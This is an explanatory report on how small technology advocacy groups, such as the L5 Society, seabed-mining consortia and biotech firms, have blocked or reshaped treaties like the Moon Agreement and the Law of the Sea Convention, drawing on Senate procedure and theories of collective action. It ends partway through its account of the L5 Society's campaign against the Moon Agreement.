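# How small technology advocacy coalitions have blocked or reshaped international treaties

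## How a treaty takes effect and where it can be stopped

A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. Treaties allocate radio frequencies, ban weapons and divide up fishing grounds, and a few set rules for a technology before it works. Several small campaigns on behalf of such technologies have a reputation for stopping a treaty or forcing governments to rewrite it. The L5 Society, an American club for space settlement, fought the Moon Agreement of 1979. A handful of companies that hoped to mine metals from the ocean floor fought the seabed mining rules in Part XI of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Biotechnology companies and researchers have fought over treaties on biodiversity, biosafety and cloning. Anyone who hopes for or fears an international agreement on artificial intelligence has reason to care how much credit these groups deserve.

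A small technology advocacy coalition is a campaign with few members, little money or little economic weight that promotes the development or use of a particular technology. A club of 4,000 space enthusiasts clearly qualifies. Five consortia that hoped to found a seabed mining industry are a harder case. They had few representatives, but they were not poor, and their parent companies included Lockheed and U.S. Steel. They qualify because seabed mining itself had no commercial output and almost no economic weight. A national drug industry is not small. Its leading firms might be few enough to qualify, but it has large revenues, a large workforce and permanent lobbyists. This report includes it for comparison because a large industry and a hobby club sometimes seem to get the same result from the same institutions.

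### From negotiation to entry into force

Governments first negotiate a text. Any state can stay away, and a state whose participation matters can win concessions by threatening to. The delegates then adopt the text, which makes the wording final but doesn't bind any state. How much power a single objector has at this stage depends on the voting rule. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies how states make treaties, a conference adopts a text by a vote of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Many conferences instead work by consensus, so a text passes only if no delegation formally objects. A campaign can then hold up adoption by persuading a single government to object.

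One country can block a treaty in a body that works by consensus, but supporters can sometimes take the text to another body. In August 1996 India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty at the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that works by consensus. Supporters took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which can decide by vote, and the Assembly adopted it that September.

After a treaty is adopted, states can sign it to endorse it formally, but a state usually takes on the obligations only when it ratifies. Before ratifying, it must get whatever approval its own law requires, often a vote in parliament. The treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified, and it binds only those that have. Most multilateral treaties (those with three or more parties) need only a certain number of ratifications, so a reluctant state can keep itself out but cannot stop the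 rest. The test ban treaty, however, must be ratified by all 44 states it names. Woolf (2015), in *Renegotiating Arms Control Agreements*, counted 36 that had done so, and Russia has since revoked its ratification. The treaty is still not in force thirty years after its adoption.

### The Senate and the two-thirds rule

In the United States, the president's negotiators agree on the text, and the president decides whether to sign the treaty and whether to send it to the Senate. A signed treaty goes no further if the president doesn't submit it. As a senator, Barack Obama joined a letter urging President George W. Bush to submit the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which the United States had signed. Kelley and Pevehouse note in *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior* that the treaty was still at the State Department six years into Obama's own presidency.

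A treaty that reaches the Senate goes to the Committee on Foreign Relations. According to the Congressional Research Service's guide *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), the committee can report the treaty to the full Senate, with or without a favourable recommendation, or do nothing. If it does nothing, the treaty stays with the committee from one Congress to the next, possibly for decades, rather than lapsing or returning to the president. Much therefore depends on the committee's chair, who decides whether and when to hold hearings. Buys's *An Empirical Look at U.S. Treaty Practice* (2014) gives the example of Jesse Helms, who as chair from 1995 to 2001 stalled or blocked a series of multilateral treaties.

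If the committee reports a treaty, the majority leader has to find time for it on the Senate floor, where opponents can prolong the debate. The final vote is on a resolution of advice and consent, which passes only if two thirds of the senators present support it. Even after the Senate consents, only the president can ratify the treaty, and a president who dislikes the Senate's conditions may decline.

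With all 100 senators present, 67 must vote yes, so 34 can block a treaty. Absences lower both numbers. With 90 present, 60 votes suffice and 31 senators can block. A treaty can therefore fail even when a comfortable majority supports it. In March 1920, the Senate voted 49 to 35 in favor of the Treaty of Versailles, seven votes short of the required two-thirds.

Each state has two senators whatever its population, so 34 senators can come from as few as 17 states. The 17 least populous states, from Wyoming up to Kansas, have 25.2 million of the country's 341.8 million people, or 7.4 percent, based on the July 2025 estimates announced in the U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. Population Growth Slows Due to Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026). California alone has 39.4 million people.

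The 7.4 percent is only a mathematical minimum. The 17 states include Vermont, Hawaii and Rhode Island as well as Wyoming and the Dakotas, and their senators seldom vote as a bloc. Real blocking minorities form mostly along party lines and represent far more people. Still, when one party already leans against a treaty, a campaign may need to persuade only a few senators to defeat it.

The best-documented recent example is the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which is not a technology treaty. In December 2012 the Senate voted 61 to 38 for it, five votes short of two thirds. Taylor (2019), in *Senate Treatment of Select International Agreements, 2013–2018*, attributes the defeat to outside groups, above all a homeschooling association whose members feared for parents' right to teach their children at home. Several Republican senators who had signalled support changed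 their minds at the last minute. Taylor, who joined the committee's staff as a lawyer two months after the vote, thinks the fear was baseless.

A small campaign could plausibly move five votes, but later events make it less certain that the homeschoolers deserve the credit. The committee tried again and, by Taylor's account, resolved the homeschooling issue, but other objections replaced it and the votes were still missing. The homeschoolers may have changed the result in 2012, or they may have only supplied a reason to senators who would have found another one.

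### Treaties that never get a vote

Open defeats like that one are rare. The Senate approves the great majority of the treaties it receives, most of them without conditions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001). When a treaty lacks support, senators usually leave it in committee, which spares the negotiators embarrassment and avoids a public quarrel with other governments. Woolf cites one analyst's count that, across US history, 22 treaties were voted down and 108 were blocked without a vote. The count covers only treaties that met resistance in Congress, so it leaves out those that presidents never sent to the Senate. Kelley and Pevehouse looked at multilateral treaties since 1967 and found that a quarter of those the United States signed never completed the process.

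Part of their explanation is that treaties take up floor time. A few determined opponents, far fewer than the 34 needed to defeat a treaty, can threaten a debate so long that the majority leader prefers to spend the days on something else. Other treaties remain pending because nobody pays attention to them. Taylor describes how committee staff got 17 narrow treaties through between 2013 and 2018, on subjects such as extradition and fisheries, by picking ones that could pass unanimously and keeping outside groups from noticing them.

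A campaign against a treaty is hard to judge when the treaty dies in committee, because there is no roll-call vote. Nobody can count the senators who changed their minds, and a group that lobbied against the treaty can claim credit whether or not it had any effect.

### Agreements that avoid the two-thirds vote

Presidents can also make international agreements without a two-thirds vote, through what are called executive agreements. International law treats a binding executive agreement like any other treaty, so the difference need not matter to other countries.

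Executive agreements have made up well over 90 percent of US international agreements since the late 1930s, according to *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith, 2020). The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023) puts the share of treaties since the Second World War era below 7 percent. In 1930 the United States concluded 25 treaties and 11 executive agreements; in 1999 it concluded 26 and 199. Presidents have also sent fewer treaties to the Senate since then. Hathaway and colleagues count about 23 a year under Clinton, 12 under George W. Bush and five under Obama, then five in total during Trump's first three and a half years.

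Most executive agreements are congressional-executive agreements, which rest on an ordinary law passed by both houses. Congress usually authorises them in advance, often in loose terms, and the president can conclude an agreement before Congress knows it exists. For some subjects, including trade, Congress votes on the finished text, which needs a majority in each house rather than two thirds of the Senate. Other executive agreements carry out an earlier treaty or rest on the president's constitutional powers alone. Those resting on the president's powers alone are controversial but uncommon. One study found that they made up 5.5 percent of all US agreements from 1946 to 1972.

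The Senate is harder to avoid than the 90 percent figure suggests, because that figure includes many routine two-party agreements on matters such as foreign aid. The Congressional Research Service counted 415 treaties and 6,381 executive agreements between 1980 and 1999. Of the multilateral agreements, 155 were treaties and 294 were executive agreements, so about a third went to the Senate as treaties. Most arms control agreements have also gone to the Senate as treaties, because the Senate insisted on it.

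Avoiding the Senate has drawbacks. Nyarko (2019), in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, found that treaties last longer than congressional-executive agreements. An agreement that avoids the Senate can also be weaker. Taylor recounts that the Obama administration negotiated the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change to leave out significant binding commitments that might have required the Senate's approval. Senators thus helped weaken an agreement they never voted on, and anyone choosing the legal form of an AI agreement would have to consider that the same could happen to it.

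### Conditions, and the difference between blocking and reshaping

A state can join a treaty without accepting every provision. A reservation is a statement, made when signing or ratifying, that excludes or changes the legal effect of certain provisions for that state. The United States might, for example, refuse to let the International Court of Justice settle disputes under the treaty. An understanding records how the state interprets a provision without changing the obligation. U.S. senators can attach either by simple majority. Buys found such conditions on 11 to 12 percent of the multilateral treaties the United States joined in the 1960s and 1970s, and on 34 percent in the 2000s.

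Conditions can win over a senator who objects to one clause, but some treaties forbid reservations, though the Foreign Relations Committee has long resisted such bans. Conditions may also fail because the stated objection isn't the senator's real reason for voting no. For the second attempt at the disabilities convention, Taylor and other staff drafted three reservations, eight understandings and two declarations to answer the critics, but the treaty still lacked the votes.

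A treaty is blocked if a state whose participation matters does not join it, or if governments never conclude it. It is reshaped if its text or operation changes to meet an objection. The test ban of 1996, which the U.S. Senate rejected in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, is blocked. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 was reshaped. It limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and many senators doubted that American instruments could measure Soviet explosions from a distance. The Senate did not vote on the treaty until Washington and Moscow had negotiated new verification protocols, which they signed in 1990, and it then consented. Woolf describes four arms control treaties that ran into trouble in the Senate over six decades, and this was the only one that the United States renegotiated. The new talks delayed entry into force by nearly 15 years, although both governments had pledged to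 observe the limit in the meantime.

The same treaty can be both reshaped and blocked. Governments changed the seabed rules of the Law of the Sea Convention in 1994, largely to meet American objections, and the United States has still not joined. Reshaping is usually easier to trace than blocking, because one can compare the old and new texts with what a group had asked for. Even if the changes closely match the group's requests, the government might have made the same demand unprompted.

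### The common heritage of mankind

Opponents of the Moon Agreement and Part XI especially objected to a principle found in both, the common heritage of mankind. Under this principle, an area and its resources belong to no state and are to be managed for the benefit of all. Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador, brought it into UN diplomacy in 1967 when he proposed it for the deep seabed. He worried that the few countries with the necessary technology would divide the ocean floor among themselves. In 1970 the General Assembly declared the seabed beyond national jurisdiction to be the common heritage of mankind. No state voted against the declaration, and the United States voted in favour.

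Countries could agree on the phrase partly because it could be read in different ways. Industrial countries could take it to mean that nobody owned the seabed and that companies might mine it under light rules. Many developing countries wanted an international body to run the mining and share out the proceeds. The General Assembly strengthened their position in May 1974 when it proclaimed a New International Economic Order, a programme backed by former colonies to change the terms of world trade and finance. Its supporters thought those terms still favoured the industrial countries long after independence. *Celestial Aspirations, Terrestrial Realities* (Kroiß 2026) argues that the Moon Agreement belonged to the same struggle over who would write the rules and who would benefit.

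That is persuasive for the 1970s, though Pardo's proposal came seven years before the programme and had wider support at first. By the time the two treaties were ready, many American companies and politicians associated the phrase with international control and shared revenue, and the mining companies and advocates of space settlement fought that interpretation.

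## Four explanations of why small campaigns have succeeded

The United States has joined neither the Moon Agreement nor the Law of the Sea Convention. Advocates of space settlement and mining companies wanted this outcome in the early 1980s, but that doesn't show they caused it. There are four competing explanations. The first is that small groups with a lot at stake organise better than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. The second is that powerful states and major industries decide the outcome, and a small group on the same side has little influence. The third is that rules such as the Senate's two-thirds vote let a few objectors stop a treaty. The fourth, which the critics themselves tend to give, is that the treaties were badly written. More than one of these explanations could be true, but they differ enough for the historical record to count against some of them.

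### Organised minorities decide

Until the 1960s, many political scientists assumed that people with a common interest would organise to defend it, and that the bigger group would usually win. Arthur Bentley, whose 1908 book *The Process of Government* inspired this school, imagined a town where a few owners of heavy wagons were ruining the roads. He thought the town's taxpayers were bound to win in the end, even if many of them never heard of the dispute.

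Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explained why large groups might well lose. Better roads benefit every taxpayer, including those who did nothing to get them. Each taxpayer therefore does best by leaving the work to others, and in a large group one person's contribution makes no visible difference. Olson wrote in *collective action* (2008), an article for a dictionary of economics, that the incentive to act shrinks steadily as the group grows. In a group of ten identical members with a shared interest, each gets a tenth of the benefit of whatever it does for the group, while in a group of a million each gets a millionth.

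Suppose a treaty would cost five mining firms $40 million each and give 100 million people $10 each. The firms would lose $200 million and the public would gain $1 billion, so on a simple count the treaty is worth having. If a $5 million lobbying campaign would raise the chance of defeating the treaty by 25 percentage points, it is worth $10 million to each firm, a quarter of the $40 million at stake. One firm would therefore pay for the whole campaign even if the other four gave nothing, and if all five split the bill, each would pay $1 million.

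The public could match that campaign's spending if each person gave five cents. But no one person's five cents would decide the outcome, and collecting the money would cost more than it is worth. If writing a letter improved the treaty's chances by one in a million, the letter would be worth a thousandth of a cent to its writer. Most people therefore leave the lobbying to the firms.

Olson called a group "privileged" when at least one member gains enough to pay for the whole effort, as in this example. He called it "latent" when it is so large that no member's contribution is noticeable. A latent group can still organise if it can force people to join or offer them something that outsiders don't get, which Olson called a selective incentive. The American Farm Bureau, a large farmers' organisation, grew largely because members got insurance and dividends from its cooperatives. Its membership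 rose quickly even in years when its policies were unpopular. Industries seldom need to compel or reward members in this way because they contain so few firms. Of the 421 metal products trade associations that Olson cites, 153 had fewer than 20 members.

People who credit small campaigns often also cite prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. It holds that people give more weight to a possible loss than to a gain of the same size. A proposed treaty gives a technology's supporters something definite to lose. Michaud (1986), a history of the American space movement, quotes one of the movement's leaders on how much harder it was to rally people for something abstract and in the future than against something immediate. A treaty solves that problem by giving supporters something immediate to oppose.

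The experimental evidence that threats mobilise people is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. For *Threat as a Motivator of Political Activism* (2004), Miller and Krosnick worked with an abortion rights organisation in Ohio that sent fundraising letters to 9,000 women, all registered Democrats. Each woman received, at random, a letter that warned of new restrictions on abortion, one that described bills to widen access, or one that did neither. The warning brought in 11 donations, the hopeful letter 10 and the neutral letter 6. Miller and Krosnick report a marginally significant effect for the threat and none for the opportunity, but the two letters differed by only one donation. The women could also sign a postcard to President Clinton, and 1.52 percent of those who got the hopeful letter did so, against 0.91 percent for the warning and 1.08 percent for the neutral letter. The same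 researchers had found in earlier surveys that people who felt threatened gave more money. Threats may well help with fundraising, but it would be rash to base an explanation of treaty politics on them.

A more serious difficulty is that the L5 Society, unlike five firms with $40 million each at stake, had thousands of members, most of whom stood to lose no money. By Olson's reasoning, they should not have taken part. Elinor Ostrom recalls that other scholars came to call Olson's claim the "zero contribution thesis", and taken literally it is plainly too strong. Olson conceded that his theory was of little use for explaining charities, religious lobbies and groups devoted to lost causes.

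One reply is that people get more kinds of benefit from joining. Michaud relies on the political scientist Terry Moe, who argued in 1980 that people also join for moral or ideological satisfaction and often overestimate their own influence. Olson had suggested another explanation in a footnote on utopian movements. If believers expect an almost infinite benefit, even a minute increase in its probability is worth a real sacrifice, and a large group can then behave like a privileged one. This fits people who hoped to live in space rather well. But Olson also saw that if every donation counts as rational by definition, no evidence can refute the theory.

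### Larger interests decide

Even if Olson's theory correctly identifies who lobbies, the officials they lobby may not have needed persuading. Realists, one of the main schools in international relations, start from the fact that states have no government above them and so must look after their own security and power. They hold that strong states join the treaties that suit them and stay out of the rest. John Mearsheimer, a well-known realist, has argued that international institutions largely reflect the distribution of power and have little influence of their own.

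Realists also stress relative gains. A government may turn down a treaty that would make its country richer if the treaty would help a rival more. A country that leads in a technology has more reason to refuse, because common rules could slow it down or force it to share what it knows. It would stay out with or without a lobby. A small group opposed to the treaty then supplies witnesses, arguments and a show of public support for a decision officials had already made.

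Realism is hard to test because anyone can find a national interest that fits a decision once the decision is known. Officials within one government often disagree about what the national interest requires, so Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, suggested treating "the state" as a plural noun. Zecevic (2017), in the master's thesis *Governing the Global Commons*, ran a rough test of realism against liberal institutionalism, a rival theory that gives institutions more credit for helping states cooperate. The thesis compared six assumptions from each theory with the ratification records of the Moon Agreement and the Law of the Sea Convention. Both theories fit the records equally well, so we can't use these cases to choose between them. A realist can answer this objection by defining the national interest as what the defence ministry and other departments wanted before anyone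 campaigned. If those departments already opposed the treaty, the realist has a good case.

There is a version of this explanation for industries too. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1977 that business holds a "privileged position" in democracies. Governments depend on private investment and cannot simply order it, so officials worry about companies' reactions before any lobbyist calls. Falkner (2009), in *Business and Global Climate Governance*, accepts this but points out that business is often divided. A treaty rarely affects all companies alike:

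- Companies that sell in many countries may want one international rule, while companies that sell only at home resist it.
- A company with better technology may welcome a standard that its competitors will struggle to meet.
- Retailers may back strict standards to reassure customers when their suppliers will bear most of the cost.

Such splits make it easier for governments to act. The global chemical industry was the first sector to support international limits on ozone-depleting substances, while many domestic industries that used them resisted for much longer. European supermarkets took genetically modified food off their shelves against the wishes of biotechnology firms. By Falkner's reasoning, a small industry's campaign is most likely to succeed when no large business wants the treaty.

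Jennifer Clapp's *Transnational Corporate Interests and Global Environmental Governance* (2003) compares two treaties that involved many of the same companies. The makers of pesticides and genetically modified seeds accepted a phase-out of certain long-lasting toxic chemicals but resisted strict rules on trade in modified organisms. Clapp attributes much of the difference to changes in how profitable pesticides and seeds were. Organisation alone doesn't explain it, because the companies were about as few and as well organised in both negotiations. The comparison explains what the companies wanted, but not whether they got it.

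Large interests do sometimes lose. The U.S. Navy has long wanted the United States to join the Law of the Sea Convention, but the Senate has never voted on it. Those who think larger interests decide can reasonably reply that the Navy doesn't want it badly enough, since American ships sail the same waters without it. But then size alone doesn't decide the outcome, because a large interest that can manage without a treaty may do little to save it from a few determined opponents, particularly if the rules favour them.

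### Rules decide

Putnam describes treaty making as a game that national leaders play at two tables. At one they bargain with foreign governments, and at the other with legislators, agencies and interest groups at home, who must approve the result. A government's win-set is the range of possible agreements that would get the necessary approval at home in a yes-or-no vote. Two governments can reach an agreement only where their win-sets overlap.

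As another example, suppose a treaty would send a share of mining revenue to an international fund, and the other countries insist on at least 20 percent. In a 100-member Senate, 40 senators would accept any share up to 40 percent, 15 would accept up to 30 percent, 15 would accept up to 25 percent, and 30 would reject any such treaty. If the treaty needed only a simple majority, the Senate's win-set would run from zero to 30 percent, because 55 senators would accept 30 percent. If it needed 67 votes, the win-set would stop at 25 percent, which 70 senators would accept. A deal is possible under either rule because both limits are above the 20 percent that the other countries require.

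Now a small campaign persuades four of the senators whose limit was 25 percent to go no higher than 15. This would make no difference under simple majority rule, but under the two-thirds rule it shrinks the win-set to between zero and 15 percent, because only 66 senators now accept any higher share. The win-set no longer overlaps with what the other countries will accept, so the campaign has blocked the treaty. If the other countries had been willing to accept 10 percent, the same four senators would have pushed the deal down to between 10 and 15 percent, and the campaign would have reshaped the treaty without blocking it.

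A narrow win-set can therefore be a bargaining advantage. During the Panama Canal treaty talks in the 1970s, the American secretary of state repeatedly reminded the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the result. A narrow win-set can also backfire, because foreign governments grow wary of making concessions to a president who may not be able to get the treaty ratified.

A win-set also narrows when people would lose little without an agreement, a factor Putnam stresses. Such people have little reason to accept a treaty they dislike, and a large, self-sufficient country such as the United States contains many of them. When losses or benefits fall on a few people, those few are likely to have special influence over ratification. Publicity can shrink the win-set further if it draws in people who don't much mind if the talks fail. Leaders can also widen the win-set, as when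 President Carter's staff offered wavering senators public works projects and other favours to get the canal treaty through.

George Tsebelis's theory of veto players generalises the argument. A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo, and a veto point is a stage at which one person, committee or minority can stop an agreement. In general, change becomes harder as the number of veto players rises and as their views move further apart. An extra veto player who agrees with an existing one makes no difference. For example, a committee chair who shares the views of the senator casting the 67th vote adds no obstacle, but a far more hostile chair can be decisive.

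This favours whoever prefers the status quo. For a technology that hardly exists yet, the status quo is usually an absence of specific rules, which often suits its advocates. They need to persuade only one veto player, and can try the others in turn, without having to win the general argument or propose anything better. Advocates who want to lift an existing ban are at a disadvantage for the same reason, because they need every veto player to agree.

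Critics reply that a constant rule cannot explain varying results. The two-thirds requirement has stood since 1789, and the Senate still approves most treaties. It approved the Outer Space Treaty unanimously in 1967, under the same rule that later threatened the Moon Agreement. Defenders answer that rules determine how much opposition is enough to block a treaty, while something else determines how much opposition there is. Putnam likewise says that the two-level game needs a separate theory of what domestic groups want and how powerful they are, and that several theories would do. On this view, rules mostly complement the other explanations, because they affect how much a given level of opposition matters. Unlike the others, though, the explanation based on rules predicts that opponents who defeat a treaty under a two-thirds rule should often fail against a similar agreement that needs only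 a majority.

### The text decides

Opponents of a treaty usually explain their success more simply, by saying that the treaty was bad. Negotiators may leave a central term undefined because they couldn't agree on its meaning, or promise to settle the difficult rules later. They may impose duties that no inspector can check, or ask companies to invest without telling them whether they will keep what they produce, a risk companies can see without a lobbyist's help. On this view, officials listened to small groups because the groups had read the text and found real defects, and a better-drafted treaty would have given them little to object to.

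Some research on treaty design is consistent with this explanation. Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal argued in 2001 that governments choose the features of an agreement to suit the problem it addresses, and that uncertainty about the future makes flexibility more valuable. The future of a technology that nobody has yet used is highly uncertain. Negotiators who set detailed, hard-to-revise rules for it invite objections that a review after ten years or a simple amendment procedure might have avoided.

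The Threshold Test Ban Treaty best supports this explanation, because the Senate approved it once better verification had met its objection. The disabilities convention counts against the explanation, because conditions drafted to answer the critics didn't win the missing votes. Often the only way to find out whether a stated objection is sincere is to meet it and see whether the opponents change their minds.

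Zecevic also points out that the Law of the Sea Convention contains the phrase "common heritage of mankind," which scholars commonly blame for the Moon Agreement's failure. By 2017 the convention had 168 parties and the Moon Agreement had 17, which suggests that the phrase alone didn't cause the failure. The agreement's wording may still have mattered, because the two treaties differed in more than this phrase. The convention also gave coastal states and navies things they wanted, and many industrial countries joined only after the changes of 1994.

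### Where the predictions differ

| Explanation | Timing | When a small lobby and a large one disagree | Treaties that passed despite opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organised minorities | The campaign begins when a definite loss comes into view, and officials change position afterwards. | The small lobby beats a large group that hasn't organised, but has no special advantage over an organised one. | The opponents were too scattered to organise, or they met organised supporters. |
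| Larger interests | The powerful state or industry is already hostile when the campaign begins. | The side with more economic or military weight wins. | A powerful state wanted the treaty, or large companies disagreed among themselves. |
| Rules | The treaty stops at a veto point, and its prospects change with elections, committee chairs or voting rules. | The side that needs fewer votes wins, which is usually the side defending the status quo. | Leaders won over the last few votes, or took a route with fewer veto players. |
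| Text | Objections begin when particular wording appears and fade once governments change it. | The side with the sounder objection wins, whatever its size. | The text had no serious defect, or negotiators repaired it. |

When a small group and a powerful one oppose the same treaty and it fails, the result fits all of these explanations. Cases in which a small lobby opposes a large one are far more useful. If the small lobby keeps winning, it is hard to argue that larger interests decide the outcome, though it may still be unclear whether the small lobby won because of its organisation or because of the voting rule. Comparing agreements approved by different routes can help settle this. If the same well-organised opponents defeat an agreement that needs the votes of 67 senators but fail to stop a similar one that the president can conclude alone, the rule made the difference.

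Olson's theory predicts that small lobbies will succeed mainly on narrow questions. Industries get tariffs and tax breaks because they are normally the only organised force on such questions. On questions that divide the whole country, they face unions and other large organisations and lose that advantage. In the years Olson studied, the National Association of Manufacturers, an American business lobby dominated by a few giant companies, spent as much as $5.5 million a year on politics and still failed to prevent measures it opposed. A small technology lobby should therefore do best while a treaty is obscure. If it wins when the treaty is front-page news and the other side has organised too, Olson's theory doesn't explain why.

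### How to test a claim of influence

A campaign had influence if the outcome would have been different, or at least less likely, without it. This standard is harder to apply when an outcome had more causes than necessary. Suppose that the mining companies and the space settlers could each have defeated a treaty alone. If either group had been absent, the treaty would still have failed, so by this standard neither caused the defeat. It is more sensible to say that the two were jointly responsible and that neither was necessary. A campaign may also change the date of a defeat, or the terms of a treaty, without changing whether governments adopt it.

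The order of events is the easiest thing to check. If a government had turned against a treaty before the campaign began, the campaign didn't cause the change. If the government changed its mind afterwards, the campaign may have been the cause, but so may something else that happened at about the same time, such as an election. Researchers who reconstruct decisions step by step, a method known as process tracing, distinguish evidence that is necessary for a claim to be true but doesn't prove it from evidence that would be hard to explain if the claim were false. Evidence that the campaign began before the government changed its mind is of the first kind. A memo advising a minister to drop the treaty because of a particular group's letters would be of the second.

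Putnam notes that negotiators who expect a rejection at home may abandon talks before anyone votes, so a group can affect a treaty without visibly doing anything. This also makes it easy to overstate a group's influence. Some of Bentley's followers held that politicians respect the interests of unorganised people for fear that they might organise. Olson objected that this is very hard to test, because whenever a group fails to organise, a defender of the theory can say that nobody had seriously harmed its interests. A claim that officials feared a campaign therefore needs evidence that they discussed it.

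Private documents are more reliable than public ones as evidence of why a campaign succeeded. A group that depends on donations has good reason to announce a victory. A senator may prefer to attribute a vote to concerned citizens rather than a company, or to a technical flaw rather than a party leader's instructions. Diplomats have a motive to exaggerate domestic opposition, because it helps them win concessions. A British diplomat quoted by Putnam called complaints about such opposition "the natural thing to say at the beginning of a tough negotiation". An American negotiator's claim to foreign colleagues that the Senate would never accept a clause is therefore weak evidence about the Senate. A private report to the White House that lists the senators and what changed their minds is much better evidence.

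A researcher can find evidence that the documents lack by comparing a treaty with a similar one that no group opposed, or by following one treaty through several countries, only some of which had a campaign. Zecevic observes that none of the 17 states that had ratified the Moon Agreement by 2017 was engaged in human spaceflight. An American club might explain why the United States stayed out, but it's hard to see how it could have kept the other spacefaring countries out too. Such comparisons are never exact, because treaties on biotechnology and on seabed mining, for example, differ in many ways besides the presence of a lobby, and a researcher with a dozen treaties cannot adjust for all of them.

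Most accounts of small campaigns also begin with a victory and work backwards. If small groups campaign against 20 treaties and 5 fail, and 5 of another 20 similar treaties fail without any campaign, then the campaigns made no difference. But a historian who studies only the 5 defeats that followed campaigns will find determined activists in every case, and will probably find participants who believe they stopped the treaty. To avoid this mistake, historians also need to count the campaigns that lost and the treaties that failed without opposition from a campaign.

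Michaud does part of this for the American space groups. They seldom played a significant role in the major space policy decisions between 1972 and the mid-1980s, and the defeat of the Moon treaty is the only clear exception. They failed to keep studies of solar power satellites going, and the Planetary Society failed completely to get money for a mission to Halley's comet. Michaud gives two reasons why the Moon treaty was different. The groups had more powerful allies, whose main concern was the Law of the Sea, and the groups were opposing a proposal rather than asking taxpayers for large sums of money.

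## Did the L5 Society stop the Moon Agreement in the United States?

There is fairly good evidence that the L5 Society, a club of space enthusiasts, helped delay an American signature of the Moon Agreement in the winter of 1979–80. There is much less reason to think that the United States would have joined without the society's opposition. The Senate never voted on the agreement, although the usual account says that the society got the Senate to defeat it. The United States never signed it, and no president sent it to the Senate. Any effect the society had came earlier, while the Carter administration was deciding whether to sign.

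### What Article 11 left for later

The Moon Agreement grew out of a gap in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which forbids countries to claim sovereignty over the Moon or any other celestial body but has no specific rules on mining. Argentina proposed mining rules in 1970. Buono's *Governing the Moon*, a history written for NASA, treats the Argentine lawyer Aldo Armando Cocca as the agreement's most important author. In 1971 the Soviet Union proposed a draft that deliberately left mining out.

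The United States put mining back in. Roberts Owen, the State Department's legal adviser, described the history to a Senate subcommittee in July 1980, in hearings printed as the U.S. Senate's *The Moon Treaty* (1980). In April 1972 American delegates proposed a text that declared the Moon's natural resources to be the common heritage of all mankind. American critics later treated that phrase as a threat to free enterprise, but for years its main opponent was the Soviet Union. One Soviet objection was that only states, not "mankind", can have rights in international law.

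The UN committee that negotiates space law works by consensus, so the American delegation could have blocked any clause it disliked, but it did not. The committee approved the agreement on July 3, 1979, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote on December 5.

The agreement covers the Moon and every other celestial body in the solar system except the Earth. Article 11 makes these bodies and their natural resources the common heritage of mankind. No state may claim sovereignty over them, and nobody may own the surface, the subsurface or resources "in place". Owen explained that the negotiators added "in place" so that a miner could own material once it was extracted.

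The article then requires the parties to set up an international regime to govern mining when it "is about to become feasible". The regime is supposed to ensure orderly and safe development, rational management, wider opportunities to use the resources, and an equitable sharing of the benefits among the parties.

Article 11 leaves out almost everything a mining company would want to know. It doesn't settle whether the regime would be an organisation or just a set of rules, how countries would vote in it, or whether it could refuse a licence, limit production or take a share of the profits. A later conference was to decide all this, and Owen expected it to meet in 15 to 30 years. States that joined the agreement would have to negotiate in good faith, but they could turn down the result. Owen said the US Senate would also have to approve a second treaty.

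The conference might also be small. Eilene Galloway, a space law specialist who had written a study of the agreement for the Senate committee, pointed out that only parties to it could call a conference. Once the agreement had been in force for five years, a third of the parties could request a conference, which would be held if a majority agreed. If nine countries had joined, five could call one.

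### The society and its lobbyist

Keith and Carolyn Henson, who ran a small electronics firm in Tucson, founded the L5 Society in August 1975. They had read an article by the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill, who wanted to build large colonies in space. L5 is a point in the Moon's orbit where the gravity of the Earth and the Moon would help keep a colony in position. The society's declared goal was to disband at a mass meeting in a space colony. According to Michaud, it had 126 members in November 1975 and about 3,000 in 1978. By 1980 it had about 4,000.

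The colonies were to be built largely from lunar material, so rules that discouraged mining the Moon threatened the whole plan. Many members also worried about personal freedom in space. Keith Henson complained that the agreement protected no civil rights and authorised warrantless searches, apparently because it lets countries visit each other's stations on the Moon.

The society's leaders learned of the draft in the spring of 1978 but organised against it only after the UN committee had approved it. Even then they disagreed. Jerry Pournelle, a science fiction writer and candidate for the society's presidency, reportedly thought the fight was a waste of money, and an international lawyer on the board favoured the agreement.

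In August 1979 Carolyn Henson telephoned Leigh Ratiner, a Washington lawyer and lobbyist, who told her that defeating the Moon Agreement would cost about $100,000. That came to roughly $25 for each L5 Society member, and Michaud reports that the campaign cost less. The society's board voted in September to fight the agreement and hired Ratiner.

Ratiner knew little about space colonies, but he knew the principle at stake well and saw the Moon Agreement as part of a dispute he had worked on for a decade. He joined the American delegation to the Law of the Sea negotiations in 1969 and was its chief negotiator on seabed mining for the four years up to January 1977. When Henson called, he was already lobbying against parts of the draft seabed rules, and he later became one of the main designers of the Reagan administration's policy on them.

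On September 6, 1979, the House Subcommittee on Space Science and Applications heard testimony from Ratiner and Neil Hosenball, the NASA lawyer who had helped negotiate the agreement. Ratiner (1979) warned that ratifying it would shut American private enterprise out of the commercial use of space. Volunteers he had briefed went from office to office on Capitol Hill, while L5 members elsewhere wrote and telephoned. John Breaux, a Louisiana congressman and friend of Ratiner's who disliked some of the seabed rules, also invited him to testify.

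Once there was some concern in the House, Ratiner turned to the staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. He told Michaud he wanted to show them that "it was not just me plus 3,000 kooks". He also gave them a draft letter to Secretary of State Cyrus Vance. The committee's chair, Frank Church, and its senior Republican, Jacob Javits, then wrote to Vance urging the United States not to sign the agreement. Breaux sent a similar letter.

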